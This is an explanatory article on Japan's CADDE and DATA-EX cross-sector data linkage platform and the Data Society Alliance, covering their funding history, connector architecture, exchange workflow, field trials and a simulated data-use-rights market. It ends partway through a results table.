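# Japan's cross-sector data linkage platform (CADDE and DATA-EX) and the Data Society Alliance

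## How a government research programme led to the platform and the association

Japan's cross-sector data linkage platform is a set of software and supporting services that lets organisations in fields such as farming, transport and disaster response find and exchange data without pooling it in one place. Its core software is CADDE (Connector Architecture for Decentralized Data Exchange), which companies and research institutes developed with government research funding between 2018 and early 2023. The Data Society Alliance (DSA), an association of companies, public bodies and universities, took over CADDE and builds on it under the name DATA-EX.

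### Separate systems

When the work began, research projects in Japan were already linking data within farming, disaster response and automated driving, according to *分野間データ連携基盤の整備に向けた方針*, a Cabinet Office policy paper in draft by April 2018. But the state, local governments and companies still kept their data in scattered places, with few links between sectors. Each sector had its own formats, access rules and catalogue (a searchable list that describes datasets without containing them).

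Different fields also used different words for the same thing. *データ利活用における社会的状況と富士通の取り組み*, a 2020 article by Matsutsuka (松塚), Takahashi (高橋) and colleagues in Fujitsu's technical review, gives the example of "primary school", which may correspond to "temporary evacuation site" in another field's data. A program that matches the two datasets by name will miss the connection.

In a fiscal 2019 trial, the electronics company NEC built a city information service in Toyama from restaurant, bicycle-hire and route-search data, then moved it to Takamatsu, where some data was missing, withheld or inconsistent. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) reports in *スマートシティアーキテクチャ構築* that common formats and private systems with ready-made programming interfaces cut development time by about 80% compared with building from scratch. Both cities already ran the same open-source software, FIWARE, so cities with less in common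 would probably save less.

Some systems linked up in pairs. SIP-adus, a government programme for automated driving, opened a traffic data portal that regularly collected catalogue entries from the disaster-response system and a national geospatial centre. Pairwise linking works for a handful of systems, but ten systems make 45 possible pairs, and somebody has to build and maintain each link.

A single central store would avoid that, but Matsutsuka and colleagues explain that the researchers expected it to fail because the sectors run independently. The researchers chose to leave data, catalogues and vocabularies with each sector and to put a connector at the sector's edge. A connector is software through which an organisation offers, requests, sends and receives data. Once all connectors follow the same procedure, an organisation needs only one connector instead of a separate link to every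 partner.

The design also had a political reason. Koshizuka and Dobashi (2024), in *The next generation data infrastructure in Japan*, describe a growing fear that third parties who neither create nor use data will monopolise their collection and distribution. Europe and Japan have both responded with data sovereignty, the holder's power to decide who may know of, receive and use its data. Koshizuka and Dobashi also include the principle that the law of the place where data are collected or stored should govern them. The DSA defines data sovereignty more narrowly, as the holder's control over whether to supply data and whether to reveal that they exist. A data space is a group of organisations that exchange data on these terms, under common rules, while each keeps its own data.

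At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed "Data Free Flow with Trust" (DFFT). According to Matsutsuka and colleagues, the idea is that no single country should monopolise the data on which competitiveness depends, so data should cross borders freely, provided that rules protect personal privacy and confidential business and national-security information. DFFT is a policy aim and prescribes no software. The decision to build the platform dates from 2018, so DFFT cannot have been the original motive, but the DSA now presents DATA-EX as a way to put DFFT into practice.

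### The research programme

The money came from the Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP), which the Cabinet Office has run since fiscal 2014. A government council for science and technology chooses the themes and their directors and sets their budgets. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2018), each director chairs a committee of the ministries concerned, and the work is meant to run from basic research to commercial use. The second phase had twelve themes and lasted from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2022. The government set aside ¥32.5 billion for it in the fiscal 2017 supplementary budget.

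One of the twelve was "cyberspace infrastructure technologies using big data and AI", with Yuichiro Anzai as programme director. The theme funded cross-sector data linkage, AI that supports dealings between people in areas such as care work, teaching and customer service, and methods for making separate AI systems work together. The overall target was at least 20 practical applications that raise productivity by 10% or more, according to Anzai's closing report, *ビッグデータ・AIを活用したサイバー空間基盤技術* (安西, 2023). The planners also wanted the data platform in place within three years of 2018 and in full operation within five.

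In fiscal 2022 the whole theme received ¥2.135 billion, about 9% of the ¥24.9 billion that the Cabinet Office distributed under its *令和４年度戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）の実施方針* (2022). In May 2022 the Cabinet Office added ¥300 million for data links between smart-city regions, in its *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）（令和３年度補正予算措置分）の実施方針* (2022). Neither sum separates the platform from the rest of the theme, so it is hard to tell how much of the money went to CADDE.

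The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state research-funding agency, managed the contracts. Its *分野間データ連携基盤技術* lists the two teams it chose. The first, made up of the parent body of the National Institute of Informatics, the IT company NTT Data and the engineering software firm JIP Techno Science, was to use AI to put metadata (the descriptions attached to datasets) into a regular structure, and to test the result on data about places and times. The second, made up of Hitachi, SoftBank Technology (later SB Technology), the University of Tokyo, NEC and Fujitsu, was to build the platform itself, with guidelines for catalogues, programming interfaces and data quality. Fujitsu, for example, worked on recommending useful datasets across fields, tracing data back to their origin through several companies, and learning which words in one field correspond to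 which in another. It tried the early results in an app that combined tourist and disaster information for a large sports event.

The developers released CADDE 1.0 in 2020 and planned version 3.0 for 2022, according to NEDO's *分野間データ連携基盤技術に関する国際動向調査* (2021), an international comparison by PwC Consulting. The name CADDE was still "tentative" in that report. On 31 March 2023, the last day of the programme, Hitachi (日立製作所), the National Institute of Informatics and NEC published specifications for outside developers. Hitachi announced them on 7 April in *分野を超えてデータの発見と利用ができる仕組み「CADDE(ジャッデ)」のフィールド実証の実施、および外部仕様書などの公開について* (2023), by which time version 4.0 was available for download.

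PwC compared CADDE with other data services, starting from 174 organisations and services, most of them abroad, and studying ten closely, partly through interviews. Many of the foreign services handled data from intake to management. CADDE was designed to leave existing systems alone, so it left storage and analysis to its participants. Its catalogue and privacy functions seemed comparable to those of the other services. This design suits a ministry or company that already has a database, since it doesn't have to move its data. An organisation with no database gets less out of the software, and PwC suggested that Japan might lend storage to sectors that had none.

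In the first annual review of SIP's second phase, the Cabinet Office's *平成30年度SIP第2期課題評価結果* (2019), the programme's governing board noted that many themes were developing a "platform" and asked what exactly these platforms were and how anyone would use them. Four years later, in the Cabinet Office's *令和４年度 SIP 第２期 最終課題評価結果* (2023), the board gave the big data and AI theme an A, the fourth of seven grades, which means that results were broadly as planned. All twelve themes got an A, so the grade is very weak evidence of how CADDE itself performed.

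The reviewers commented that the data platform was close to real operation and had strong international contacts. They also wanted its developers to show what concrete results linking data would bring, draw in more organisations, and set up a team to study legal obstacles. In their comments on the second phase as a whole, they wrote that its data platforms needed more users and some mechanism to keep data coming in. The software existed by then, but the 2019 question about its use was still partly open.

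### The association

The DSA took on the job of running what the research programme produced. It largely continues an older body, the Data Trading Alliance (データ流通推進協議会), which companies and other organisations set up in November 2017 to make it safer and easier to supply and obtain data. By December 2019 the older alliance had 134 members. It had issued a standard for certifying the operators of data markets and a guide to writing data catalogues, and had begun work on an international standard for data trading with the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE. It was also a contractor in the SIP theme, for which it drew up a reference design for handling personal data under the DFFT label.

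Most of this continued in the DSA. *DATA-EXとDSAの活動* (眞野, 2024), a set of slides by the DSA's executive director, Hiroshi Mano, describes committees for technical standards, operating rules, certification, data use and international standards, which have almost the same names as those of the older alliance. The market standard went from version D2.0 to D3.0, and the IEEE work continued. The DSA also inherited a test environment from a second body, a former council for a common public-private data platform.

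Sources disagree on when the DSA was founded. The government's priority plan for a digital society gives December 2020, while the DSA gives 1 April 2021, and Koshizuka and Dobashi also give April 2021. ARC WATCHING's newsletter article *進み始めた日本の産業データ連携* (2024) dates the start of DATA-EX to December 2020, so the government's date most likely refers to that initiative and the April date to the association as it now exists. If so, the April date is the better one for the DSA itself.

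The DSA's stated purpose is the fair and free circulation of data across fields, through cooperation between industry, government and universities. Its listed activities include providing DATA-EX, setting technical and operating standards, certifying businesses, studying legal problems and making proposals to ministries. Eight committees carry out this work. Five match those of the older alliance, and the other three cover trials, links with universities and links with local government. A task force for DATA-EX assigns work to all eight. The task force's named members in 2024 included Mano and a Koshizuka, listed only by surname. Noboru Koshizuka of the University of Tokyo had been a deputy director of the SIP theme.

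On 1 June 2024 the DSA had 177 members, whom Mano (眞野, 2024) lists in *データ基盤『DATA-EX』によるデータ連携・利活用*:

| Class | 27 December 2023 | 1 June 2024 | Annual fee | Helps choose directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular A | 31 | 29 | ¥400,000 | yes |
| Regular B | 30 | 27 | ¥300,000 | yes |
| Supporting | 43 | 40 | ¥100,000 | no |
| Special (associations, research bodies) | 49 | 50 | none | no |
| Local governments | 17 | 18 | not listed | not listed |
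| Individuals | 10 | 13 | not listed | not listed |

Total membership fell from 180 to 177 in five months. Regular and supporting members, nearly all of them companies, fell from 104 to 96, while the other groups grew from 76 to 81. The firms in the two regular classes hold the formal membership rights; special members may propose standards but have no part in choosing directors. The highest class includes Hitachi, NEC, Fujitsu, NTT Data and the Japanese arms of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, although PwC's 2021 study had listed Amazon, Microsoft and Google as likely competitors of CADDE that had little interest in linking with it.

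Mano, the executive director, also headed EverySense Japan, which took part in the CADDE trials of 2022 and 2023. In its April 2023 announcement, Hitachi names him as EverySense Japan's representative director.

### What DATA-EX came to mean

In its Comprehensive Data Strategy of 18 June 2021, the government gave SIP the job of developing the tools for linking sectors and the DSA the job of putting them into full operation as DATA-EX. Each sector would keep its own system and join through a connector. The government also wanted DATA-EX to be the hub for data exchange within Japan and the point of contact with foreign systems such as Gaia-X, a European data infrastructure project.

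The division of work was not strict, because under the same strategy the DSA was also to develop its own functions, including proof that data are original, quality assessment, analysis and visualisation. In fiscal 2022 its task force held five intensive meetings with the SIP researchers and wrote a technical specification for DATA-EX, along with papers on service levels, catalogue entries, terms of use and privacy. Mano notes that the specification describes what DATA-EX should be and differs from the existing CADDE. An organisation that runs CADDE therefore does not automatically meet the specification. When SIP's funding ended, the DSA planned to design, build and operate DATA-EX by itself. The government had meanwhile also given it the task of supplying local governments with free software for passing data between the systems of a city or region, and advising them on its use.

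The name DATA-EX took on a broader meaning as the work spread. In the 2021 strategy, it refers to a platform. In Mano's slides from early 2024, it is the collective name for the DSA's linkage portals. The mid-2024 slides repeat that definition and add a wider one, covering all the activities that supply common technology and standards so that industries can build their own data spaces. Under the wider definition, the software is called "the DATA-EX platform". In October 2024, Koshizuka and Dobashi described DATA-EX as a project through which the DSA provides technologies and standards.

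The wider meaning of DATA-EX suits an association whose members already have systems and mostly want help connecting them. It also makes progress reports harder to interpret, because an industry that "uses DATA-EX" may be running the exchange software, or it may have adopted a catalogue format or taken some advice. Progress on the platform in the narrower sense can at least be checked against a timetable. In 2018 the planners wanted full operation within five years. In 2024 the DSA was aiming for full operation in 2025. Basic data exchange began in April 2024, according to ARC WATCHING.

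## How an exchange works, from search to signed record

Suppose a local government holds population statistics for every year from 2000 to 2023, and a retailer in another city needs the figures for 2020. The DSA divides the route from one to the other into six phases: planning, discovery, contract, transfer, payment and verification. The phases come from a DSA white paper of 2022, which Ishihara and Matsutsuka (2025), in *Towards Interoperable Data Spaces*, summarise and compare with European practice. The connectors do only part of the work:

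| Phase | Connector | Supporting services | Provider and user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | no part | vocabulary repository | prepare the data; decide what data the new service needs |
| Discovery | advertises data, relays searches | catalogue-writing tool, search across catalogues | describe the data; judge whether they fit |
| Contract | can link to an outside contract service | contract management, brokers, data markets | agree the terms |
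| Transfer | requests, checks and sends | identity server, directory of connectors | decide who gets access |
| Payment | no part | a data market, if the parties use one | pay |
| Verification | supplies its log | central provenance service (optional) | compare the log with the contract |

Ishihara and Matsutsuka work at Fujitsu, which helped build CADDE. Their account covers DATA-EX as designed, because it relies on the published CADDE documents and on designs from a government project that extends CADDE. The Digital Agency's *Industrial data linkage infrastructure* describes that project, which developed connectors and cross-sector catalogues to link the systems of separate industries. Similar parts are running in a test installation of CADDE 4.0 at the University of Tokyo.

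### Where the data sit

Koshizuka, who chairs the DSA, presented the Tokyo installation in January 2024. It has two data providers and one user. Each provider runs a connector, a catalogue, an access-control program and its own file storage (Google Drive for one, a networked disk for the other). The user runs a connector and a small web application. The operator runs three servers, none of which holds the data. One confirms identities, one logs transfers and one holds the combined catalogue. A file goes from the provider's storage through the provider's connector, then through the user's connector to the user's application.

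Each connector has two programming interfaces. The internal one connects to the organisation's own databases and applications, in whatever format they already use. The external one connects to other participants and the shared services, and follows the common procedure. Because the connector translates between the two, the local government could replace its database without the retailer having to change anything.

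According to Mano, neither the platform nor its operator collects, stores or processes the data that participants exchange. This is partly a matter of data sovereignty. As long as the file stays on its own server, the local government can refuse a request or withdraw the file without asking the operator, though this control does not extend to copies it has already sent. The rule also limits what the operator can do for its own benefit. PwC Consulting supposed in its 2021 survey that centralised services gather data to promote their other products, and an operator that never receives the data has much less scope to do so.

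The drawback is that if the provider's server goes down, there may be no other copy to send. Koshizuka suggests that other nodes could keep copies of open data to speed up access. That would relax the rule against storage only for data that anyone is already free to have.

CADDE supplies only part of what a running service needs. In the plan Koshizuka presented in December 2021, the SIP researchers would write the parts that involved research, namely the connector and the functions for identity, contracts, provenance, catalogues and vocabularies. The DSA would add a directory of connectors, a dashboard, procedures for handling applications, and operating rules. The DSA's share took longer, and in 2025 Ishihara and Matsutsuka noted that the Tokyo test environment did not yet offer a DATA-EX connector.

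### Joining

The DSA's six phases begin with planning and do not cover how an organisation joins a data space. Ishihara and Matsutsuka add an "onboarding" phase from the International Data Spaces Association, which writes specifications for data spaces.

To join DATA-EX, an organisation submits its details through an online portal. The company that operates the platform checks them against DATA-EX's own standards. Such checks can cover whether the organisation exists, is eligible and has accepted the rules. If the organisation passes, the operator opens an account and issues a user ID and password.

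The organisation also needs a server for its connector. The operator checks the server and enters its address in an endpoint resolver, a directory that looks up a connector's address from an identifier for the provider or the connector. An outside certification authority issues a certificate that ties the server to its internet domain. Web browsers check the same sort of certificate when they open a secure page. The retailer's connector can use the certificate to check that it has reached the server at the registered address and not an impostor.

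In Mano's description, trusted third parties, independent of the participants, confirm that each participant is genuine, whereas in the designs that Ishihara and Matsutsuka studied, the operator does this itself. The two descriptions are compatible if the operator relies on a third party's check. If it doesn't, participants have to trust the operator's judgement of the other participants.

### Planning and search

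In the planning phase, the local government prepares its data and the retailer works out what its new service needs. The population table is stored data, kept in a file until someone requests it. DATA-EX also allows for streaming data, such as seismometer readings or vehicle positions, where each delivery is part of a growing dataset.

Software helps only a little at this stage. Providers can look for suitable terms and data models in a shared vocabulary repository and propose additions if they find none. If both sides use the same model, the retailer can load the table without converting it. Nobody at the platform checks whether the figures are right. Ishihara and Matsutsuka treat the trustworthiness of a dataset and its catalogue entry as the provider's responsibility.

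The provider writes that entry with a tool that produces a modified version of DCAT, a web standard for describing datasets. The entry goes into the provider's own catalogue. A search service then collects entries from many catalogues, including university repositories that run different catalogue software, and lets users search them all at once. A holder may keep the existence of its data private, in which case the search will not find the data.

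An entry need not correspond to a single file. In Mano's example, an entry covers population statistics from 2000 to 2023, but the user receives only the 2020 figures. After finding the series in the catalogue, the retailer therefore still has to specify the part it wants.

By 4 October 2021 the search covered 134,768 datasets from more than 1,000 organisations, including companies, local governments and universities. The catalogue was still growing, so this total does not indicate its present size. In April 2023 Hitachi and its partners were directing users to a public search site.

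Koshizuka also compared the search with data.go.jp, the government's open-data portal. The search returned from about twice to more than six times as many hits as the portal: 3,331 against 1,629 for "disaster prevention", 241 against 37 for "COVID-19", 889 against 253 for "child-rearing", and 584 against 166 for "children". Local government catalogues probably account for much of the difference, since towns and prefectures publish a lot about schools, nurseries and infections in their own areas.

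Hit counts measure how much a search covers, not how relevant its results are. Some of the 241 COVID-19 entries may be the same kind of table from dozens of towns, which helps someone comparing towns but gets in the way of someone looking for one national series. Testing relevance would require real questions and a judge to decide which results answered them. Koshizuka's comparison did not attempt this, so it is decent evidence only that the combined catalogue covered more than the portal.

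### Agreeing the terms

Mano lists three ways in which a provider and a user can come to an agreement:

- The provider posts its terms and the user accepts them. For public data, posting the terms may be enough, without any express acceptance.
- The two sides negotiate a contract of their own.
- An intermediary arranges the contract. This could be an "information bank" that manages personal data on people's behalf, a personal data store or a data market, including a market for data-use rights.

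The retailer would most likely get the population statistics on posted terms. If it also wanted a phone company's records of how crowds move through the city, it would probably have to negotiate. An intermediary may arrange the deal without handling the data, which can pass directly from the provider's connector to the user's.

The parties make their agreement outside the platform. Ishihara and Matsutsuka explain that contracts must meet legal requirements, so the parties should conclude them in a commonly used way, such as through DocuSign or another electronic contract service. The connector can work with such a service. It has no function for negotiating terms, unlike the connector in Catena-X, the European car industry's data space.

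CADDE does have a contract management function, which connectors can call when an exchange needs it, though not every exchange does. Under a mid-2024 plan that Mano presented for SIP-EX, a data space for results from SIP's third phase, restricted data require an identity check, whether paid or free, while open data are free and require none. Keeping the contract outside the platform lets companies use the lawyers and forms they already have. However, connecting to DATA-EX does not shorten the negotiation, which may well be the slowest part of an exchange of commercially sensitive data.

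### Sending the data

Once the parties have agreed, the transfer of a restricted dataset goes roughly as follows:

1. The retailer's connector looks up the address of the local government's connector in the resolver and checks the server's certificate.
2. The retailer logs in to the operator's identity server through OpenID Connect, a common login standard in which one server confirms who a user is and other systems rely on its answer. The server issues a token, a short piece of signed data that identifies the account.
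3. The retailer's connector sends the token to the local government's connector along with its request.
4. The operator's server checks that the token is valid.
5. The local government's own access-control program determines whether this account may have this dataset.
6. The local government's connector fetches the file from its storage and sends it to the retailer's connector.

Authentication (step 4) identifies the organisation requesting the data, and authorisation (step 5) determines whether it may have them. The provider makes the final decision on authorisation, so a valid account does not entitle its holder to any particular dataset. The Tokyo installation uses separate systems for the two steps, with the operator running the identity server and each provider running its own access control.

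Koshizuka finds this arrangement less tedious than the usual ways of sending files between companies. A shared cloud folder needs an account for each outside user. A file-transfer service leaves the data on another company's machine and often requires sending a password separately. Since each partner may prefer a different method, a company ends up using several. With connectors, a company can use one account and one procedure for all partners, whether it is sending data to one recipient or many. Koshizuka bases this comparison on his impressions from using the test installation, and he did not measure any savings in time or money.

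The drawback is that exchanges of restricted data depend on the operator, whose server has to confirm the identity of whoever asks for the data. If the server fails, exchanges that need an identity check stop, even when both connectors are working. In Catena-X, the provider checks the user's credentials itself. Accounts were a conventional choice when CADDE's developers adopted them. In PwC's 2021 survey of 51 data services, most identified users by account, and only a few were considering decentralised identifiers, which let an organisation manage its own digital identity.

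The local government sends more than a bare table. DATA-EX uses the term Data Distribution Package for everything that passes between the parties in an exchange, which comes to three things:

- the dataset, with any metadata inside it
- accompanying information that the dataset cannot express by itself, such as how somebody collected or edited the figures
- the terms of use.

The provider can sign the package electronically. Its software computes a signature from the contents using the provider's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the package and whether anything in it, even a single figure in the population table, has changed since. If the terms are in the same package, the retailer can't plausibly claim later that it received the table without them. A third party's timestamp can add evidence of when the package existed.

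Each package also has an identifier. Koshizuka points out that, with careful design, the retailer can use it to request the package without learning which disk or folder holds the data. An attacker who obtains the identifier therefore learns little about the provider's network.

### Payment and verification

The DSA's list of platform functions includes a connection to data markets but no payment system. The retailer pays as the contract specifies. If the parties met through a data market, that market may handle the payment, as EverySense's does.

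In the verification phase, each side checks whether the other has done what it promised, for example whether all twelve monthly deliveries arrived. Their main evidence is the connectors' logs. Normally each connector writes its own log, which stays on the participant's machine. DATA-EX also offers an optional central provenance service that collects the logs of sending and receiving. Some companies will have reason to decline it, because its operator can see who supplies whom, which a parts manufacturer, for example, may regard as a business secret.

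The central service is most useful when data pass through several hands. Mano works through a case with four organisations. A sends a dataset x to B. B processes it with a function b, which gives y = b(x), and sends y to C. C computes z = c(y) and sends z to D, which computes α = d(z) for its own use. This leaves two separate records:

| Organisation | Processing history | Transfer log |
|---|---|---|
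| A | none | A > B: x |
| B | y = b(x) | B > C: y |
| C | z = c(y) | C > D: z |
| D | α = d(z) | none |

Each line of the transfer log stands for a pair of entries. A's connector records that it sent x to B, B's connector records that it received x from A, and each side signs its own entry. Matching entries are strong evidence that the transfer took place, because A cannot produce B's signature and B cannot easily deny receipt. The pairs also form a chain, because B is the receiver in one and the sender in the next. D can therefore trace its data back to A, even if the two have never dealt with each other.

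The processing history matters because the transfer log doesn't show how the data changed along the way. Between receiving x and sending y, B may have corrected a spelling mistake or deleted nine-tenths of the rows. Substituting each line of the history into the next gives α = d(c(b(x))), so a mistake in b also affects the data that C and D work on. If A instead sends x to everyone at once, the log reads "A > B, C, D: x", and each recipient works on the original, so B's mistake doesn't affect the others.

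The processing history is harder to trust than the transfer log. The platform does no processing, so only B knows whether it applied b. A's signature covers x but not y, so B has to sign y. D could check the result by obtaining x, b and c and repeating the calculation, but B and C may be unwilling to share their methods. According to Anzai's closing report, the SIP researchers intended CADDE's provenance function to guarantee the editing history of data as well as its originality. But the central service that Ishihara and Matsutsuka describe collects logs of sending and receiving, which do not show what B did in between. Most of the services in PwC's survey had a similar weakness, because they recorded processing only as a list of queries and update times.

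Matching logs do not guarantee that a transfer took place, since two organisations could agree to sign matching entries for a delivery that never happened. More importantly, matching signatures do not show that the data are correct. If the local government's 2020 table has the population of one district wrong by a factor of ten, the retailer will receive that error with a valid signature.

The logs also cannot prove that the retailer kept to the terms. If the contract allows one market study and forbids resale, a resale through another connector might be logged, but a copy sent by e-mail would not be. To discover the e-mailed copy, the local government would need a tip-off or a right to audit the retailer, which it has to negotiate in the contract.

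## What trials and deployments have shown

CADDE's developers tested it with outside companies in four field trials between November 2022 and February 2023, the last winter of SIP's second phase. Hitachi and its partners reported in April 2023 that the connections had worked, but gave no figures for speed, cost or errors. The trials are therefore good evidence that CADDE can connect to existing systems, but hardly any evidence that it does so faster or more cheaply than a purpose-built link.

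### The four field trials

The software company Zynas connected CADDE to the SAP Ariba Network, an online service where companies find and buy from suppliers, to find out whether small Japanese firms could compete for contracts from buyers around the world. The Ariba users who took part had no complaints about the data exchange, and the developers concluded that CADDE was fit for commercial transactions. They did not report that any small firm had won an order. SAP's Japanese arm said the network had eight million member companies, all of which a CADDE user might eventually reach.

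In Sapporo, NEC linked CADDE to the city's data platform, which runs on the open-source software FIWARE. Property developers and restaurants used an app that displayed combined data on crowds, weather and events in real time. The trial revealed a problem with the way CADDE managed identities. The data were also not detailed or varied enough to improve marketing or daily operations. A rough count of visitors to the city centre, for example, does little to help a restaurant decide how many waiters it needs on a Friday evening. The developers said they would press providers for more and better data.

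EverySense Japan, whose head also runs the DSA's secretariat, built a market for data-use rights. Data have no physical form and the law does not generally protect them as property, so the company put standard terms of use into a certificate that people could buy and sell. The market used CADDE for one step, in which connectors carried data from the provider to a broker after the provider had applied to list a dataset. Six companies, including PwC Consulting and the financial technology firm MILIZE, created certificates, traded them and used them to obtain data. Everyone who answered a survey afterwards thought the system would help with current problems in data trading.

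The last trial joined the other three to a smart-city platform. NEC gave each test environment a catalogue, and Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance searched all the catalogues at once, fetched data through connectors and analysed the results. The aim was to see whether data from several sectors could help to design policies and judge risks. The company's corporate fire insurance manager said that getting basic information this way would make underwriting more efficient, and hoped eventually to find new factors for setting premiums in data from other fields. The developers also saw value in letting companies like Mitsui Sumitomo sell their own data through a market.

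The praise in all four trials comes from companies working with the developers, in a release the developers wrote. The problems in Sapporo are the most informative result because the developers had no reason to exaggerate them. The developers used what they had learned in the specifications published that March and proposed CADDE as a component for the Cabinet Office's smart-city reference design.

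### Steel certificates and research data

The most direct successor to CADDE is the industrial data linkage infrastructure. Alongside the project that built its connectors and catalogue, the Digital Agency used the fiscal 2022 supplementary budget to test data exchange in steel and other industries. In the steel trial, companies along the supply chain could digitally receive mill test reports, which accompany deliveries and certify that the metal has passed inspection. The trial also produced a draft common vocabulary for the systems used to order and receive steel. A later study with the steel industry examined the remaining obstacles to regular use.

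The software exists and a trial in steel took place, but regular use does not seem to have begun by February 2025. That month, the DSA's chairman still listed steel among the data space initiatives to be launched that year (Koshizuka 2025, *データ未来へ向けて*).

SIP-EX started from the need to share data among the fourteen themes of SIP's third phase, which range from food supply to quantum technology. A working group was to help the themes do this. Each theme was supposed to propose a use for shared data, find a test site where the data could be collected, and then specify the data it needed. According to the group's March 2024 progress report, included in Mano's mid-2024 slides, eight themes had submitted proposals. Four of these (energy, disaster response, infrastructure and mobility) had found test sites, and energy and infrastructure had also finished their data requirements.

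The four themes had three uses in mind:

- a digital model of disasters, built from infrastructure and disaster data
- a combined picture of electricity use, crowds and traffic
- a model of the links between energy and transport networks.

The requirements could be demanding. An energy researcher at Tohoku University asked for the vital signs of professional drivers, at medical accuracy and roughly every tenth of a second, along with their vehicles' position, speed and energy use. The working group also found that themes should preferably collect their data in the same places. Even if a connector links them, traffic counts from one city and electricity readings from another are of little use for studying how traffic and electricity use interact.

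Under the plan for SIP-EX, the projects would first share data among themselves through a catalogue and connectors. The portal would then open to the public and link to other data spaces, with paid data available through EverySense's commercial market. The DSA has built at least one part of this, linking SIP-EX to its own experimental data market in fiscal 2025. The DSA's account of that work does not include how many datasets SIP-EX holds or how many projects use it.

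Projects in the third phase also had other ways to share data. The land ministry reported in *国土交通データプラットフォームの利活用促進に向けた連携公募の成果* (July 2025) that its platform was adding five data sources, one of them a SIP project on green infrastructure at Tokyo Metropolitan University. The disaster theme planned to use simpler methods. In its data list, the National Research Institute for Earth Science and Disaster Resilience (NIED, 防災科研) offers a land-cover map of Japan by electronic transfer for a small area, or on a hard disk or solid-state drive for the whole country. It also lists SD cards as an option for some flood data.

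Much of the research data may never become open. In the same list, five of the seven items from one sub-project cannot be released after SIP ends because they contain or draw on commercial data. SIP-EX could in principle still pass such data to approved users under a contract, only if the original supplier's licence allows it.

### Disaster response

NIED already had its own data-sharing system, SIP4D (Shared Information Platform for Disaster Management), which gives the organisations that respond to a disaster a common picture of the situation. According to Handa (半田, 2024), researchers began developing it in 2014, during SIP's first phase, and NIED took over its operation in 2019. Eventually, 31 prefectures connected to it. The Cabinet Office built SIP4D's main functions into a new national disaster information system that started in 2024, and NIED kept the platform as a base for research.

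On 4 September 2024 the DSA and NIED began to cooperate on using DATA-EX in disaster response. NIED is probably attracted by the access to private-sector data. SIP4D developed among public bodies, and in *基盤的防災情報流通ネットワーク（SIP4D）の高度化*, Uno (宇野) sets out plans to connect it with other data platforms, including ones with data held by private companies. A cross-sector connector might supply data on shop stocks or vehicle movements, for example, without a separate link to each company.

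It is much less clear what the cooperation has produced. In February 2025 Koshizuka listed it, along with steel, among the initiatives for the coming year. In May 2026 NIED signed an agreement with the Digital Agency, which it announced in *デジタル庁と防災DXの推進に係る連携協定を締結* (2026). The agreement lists three areas: the circulation of disaster data, SIP4D and "other". The 31 prefectures use SIP4D, which does not make them users of DATA-EX.

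### Whether DATA-EX is in full operation

In mid-2024 the DSA planned to bring the DATA-EX platform into full operation in 2025, but there is no good evidence that this happened on time. The Digital Agency's March 2026 overview of its data plans, *データ連携・利活用促進に向けたデジタル庁の取組*, names the DSA as a member of a public-private council on digital ecosystems but does not mention DATA-EX or CADDE. The DSA's report on its data market from the same month does not mention a launch either. Neither document is a status report on the platform, so both could have left out a launch that did take place. Still, it would be odd for a government overview of data linkage to omit a national hub in its first year of full service.

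There is also no good evidence of who uses the platform now. The companies in the field trials were testers, and DSA members don't have to run a connector. The University of Tokyo has its test installation. Some services around the DSA are open to the public. The Kyoto Data Marketplace, for example, lets people search free and paid data about the region in one place, then redirects them to an open-data site or to EverySense's market. Mano presents it as a cheap way for a local government to offer data, since it runs on an existing server and does little beyond search. But the setup he describes does not include a CADDE connector, and staff sometimes convert the catalogue entries by hand.

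In fiscal 2025, the DSA also maintained recommended software modules for city and regional data platforms, helped revise a guide to sharing such platforms, and surveyed how local governments used them, according to its final report, *エリアデータ連携基盤推奨モジュールの管理及び自治体への運用支援等業務* (2026). This work counts as DATA-EX only in the broad sense of the name.

In February 2025, Koshizuka described government data policy as close to chaos, with too little coordination between official and private schemes. He wanted public money to cover the initial investment, with the private share rising over time, and thought the business model needed more work. Other Japanese data spaces have progressed further. Several were running as commercial services by July 2026, according to a promotional article in Nikkei Business, *実装フェーズに入った日本のデータスペース* (2026). Its leading example is a battery service under the Ouranos Ecosystem.

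### A simulated market for data

Mano argued in 2024 that local governments had built data platforms with state grants, but that these had led to few policies or businesses. He said that local data alone were too limited and that the platforms lacked income to cover their running costs. He proposed, among other measures, making the right to use data tradable.

The DSA returned to this idea in fiscal 2025 with a simulated market, described in *データ利用権取引市場について* (2026). The DSA attributes slow data trading to four problems: buyers and sellers can't find each other, holders see no reason to share, both sides worry about misuse or poor quality, and no one agrees on what data are worth. A market is meant to help with all four by putting offers in one place, paying providers, having third parties check the participants, and producing a visible price.

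Providers sell data-use right certificates. The holder of a certificate may download a particular dataset and use it on the stated terms, or resell the certificate. A third party signs each certificate to confirm that the right is valid and the data are unaltered. The certificate comes with a description of how the provider obtained and processed the data, how they are structured, and any cautions about their use. Providers can also sell certificates before the data exist.

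The DSA modelled the market on a stock exchange, where the provider is like a company issuing shares and a data broker is like a securities firm. The broker vets participants, advises the provider on terms and on how many units to issue, checks the certificate and data against the market's rules, and places orders for clients. Unlike a shareholder, who gives up a share by selling it, someone who has downloaded a dataset could sell the certificate and keep a copy of the data. The terms can forbid this, but such a rule is as hard to enforce as a ban on e-mailing the file.

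To list a dataset, the provider first prepares a prospectus covering its contents, price and terms. The market system then issues the certificates, and the provider applies for a listing date. Before trading opens, potential buyers state how much they would buy and at what price. This step, called book-building, is meant to find a sensible opening price for a dataset that has never had one. Brokers then enter offers and bids, and the system matches them.

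Eight companies and 24 people took part, from firms such as NEC, Mitsubishi Electric, Toshiba Tec and the manufacturing software company CADDi. They acted as brokers and handled both selling and buying. The datasets were dummies and no money changed hands. The previous year's trial had run the whole process. This one was meant to give participants practice as brokers and to test whether book-building led to reasonable prices.

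Fourteen listings produced these results, with five of them shown separately:

| Dataset | Issued | Offered | Sold | Offers left unsold | Bids left unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and skills in small firms | 100 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| CO2 reductions | 50 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Employees' vital signs and concentration | 80 | 57 | 3 | 54 | 22 |
| People and delivery robots in a smart building | 40 | 40 | 1 | 39 | 9 |
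| Lorry waiting times at warehouses | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
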